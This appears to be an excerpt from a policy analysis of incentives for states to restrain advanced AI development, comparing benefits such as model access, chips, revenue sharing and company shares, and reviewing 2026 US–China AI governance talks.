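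Benefits offered as payment for not building advanced AI must be ones the giver can withdraw after a breach, and they must not give the recipient the capability the agreement restricts. The answers in this table are inferences from how each benefit works.

| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread the capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | A little: users can train an imitation on its answers |
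| A copy of the model | No | Yes |
| Rented computing time | Yes, at once | Only if the renter can train models on it |
| Chips | Only future deliveries and support | Yes |
| A share of revenue | Only future payments | Not directly, but money can buy chips |

Chips fail both tests by a wide margin. An H100 can perform about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so a thousand of them would reach Scher and colleagues' upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 23 days. Those chips would cost about $31 million at the price used earlier, which is modest for an aid project. The risk also grows over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and they want to restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason. Without that restriction, in a little over four years a run of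 10<sup>22</sup> operations could match one of 10<sup>24</sup> today.

Remote use of a model does better on both tests. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom companies serve badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further and proposes that member states develop advanced AI together and share its benefits. Members would then have less reason to build their own models, but a state may still want its own because others can cut off its access to the shared ones. A reliable supply requires limits on when the provider may stop it, for example only after an independent body has found a breach.

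Revenue sharing avoids the technical risks but would not yet raise much money. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $84 billion a year. A 5 per cent share would be $4.2 billion, or about 60 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries. The value of revenue sharing as a payment depends on profits that may come later.

Benefit sharing also tends to reach the wrong states if its purpose is restraint. The countries that most need cheap AI mostly cannot build frontier models, so they have little to give up. France, South Korea and the Emirates are closer to building them, but subsidised access would appeal to them much less. Benefits could still buy a poor country's consent to inspections, which would help an agreement because a developer evading the limits might put its chips there. But payments that go only to states that seem able to build frontier models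 would need a cut-off date, like the one that fixed the number of recognised nuclear-weapon states.

### Trade clubs and a treaty without payments

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, lead writer of the Windfall Clause report, proposes a club led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and use tools such as export controls on chips to stop non-members from undercutting them. The club would have leverage because advanced chips depend on firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A member that was cut off for breaking the rules would get no new chips, but it could keep using the ones it had. The club could meet both tests if it shared access to models and rented out compute while keeping the hardware at home.

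China could weaken the club from outside. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). A country that can get models from China will want more from the club before it accepts limits. The United States has also promoted exports of complete American AI systems since 2025. Both China and the United States are therefore giving away or selling AI that they might otherwise have offered in exchange for restraint.

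Trade limits could reduce the payments needed, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify states whose AI rules meet its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Scholefield and colleagues also cite evidence that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

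They consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives, yet the treaty they recommend includes neither. It would require audits of large models, let AI safety institutes call for a halt to development that posed unacceptable risk, and make cloud companies report on their customers. They say the treaty needs the United States and China to be effective, but its provisions offer the two countries only the safety it would produce. It also does not exempt a joint international laboratory, which some other plans use to attract members. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement does offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if those incentives aren't enough. Its main text does not specify how much access a state would receive or when it would lose it.

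### Shares in the companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests letting other countries buy a stake in the leading AI companies. In the model he describes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), companies develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) under their host state's regulation and sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. States that own part of the leading companies would have less reason to start rival programmes or sabotage the leaders. Bostrom also wants stronger legal protection for foreign investors, so that the host state can't simply take the gains.

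States can already buy shares in Anthropic. The shares trade publicly, and the state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar bought into the company before it listed. But an investor who pays the market price receives no side payment. To reward a state for restraint, someone would have to sell it shares below the market price. At the higher November valuation, 1 per cent of Anthropic is worth $18 billion, so a 20 per cent discount on that stake would be worth $3.6 billion.

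Giving a state shares in an AI company transfers none of the technology, as long as the shares bring no access to the company's secrets. Withdrawing the shares is easy but damaging. Since Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, every foreign treasury has had to consider whether its own holdings are safe. If the host government can freeze the shares after a breach, it can also freeze them in an unrelated dispute. China would worry about this most, and it is also the country to which the United States would be least willing to sell shares.

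Open investment also discourages a pause, because foreign governments with shares would bear part of the loss, as would a host government with a stake. A one-year delay would cost the owner of 1 per cent of Anthropic about $1.7 billion. Bostrom's proposal could reduce the number of competitors, but it is poorly suited to slowing the leader.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China have not announced any exchange of money, chips or access for limits on AI development. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). In statements that September, the two governments established the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

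In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik. This comes closest to sharing test results, but it concerns methods, and neither side has offered to limit anything in return. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation. The article also reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead.

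After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

Chips would be the obvious thing for the United States to offer, but it is tightening restrictions on them instead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, but he made this conditional on the chips no longer being the most advanced, not on China restraining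 itself. The H200 is the best chip China can now buy under licence, and Bessent said there were few Chinese orders for it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports. A chip good enough to interest Beijing would probably also be good enough to train the models that an agreement would restrict.

Trump may also be unable to keep a promise to relax restrictions on chips. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and a bill before Congress would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Beijing would also have to consider whether a later government would restore the restrictions after China had cut back its own AI training.

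The United States and China have one arrangement in which each holds back only while the other does. In the autumn of 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China answered with broad controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both suspended these measures under a trade truce that October, which they later extended to 10 January 2027. Either side can end the truce by restoring its controls, so neither has to trust the other for long. A truce on training AI models would be harder to maintain, because exporters notice new controls immediately, while a state could hide a training run until the model was finished.
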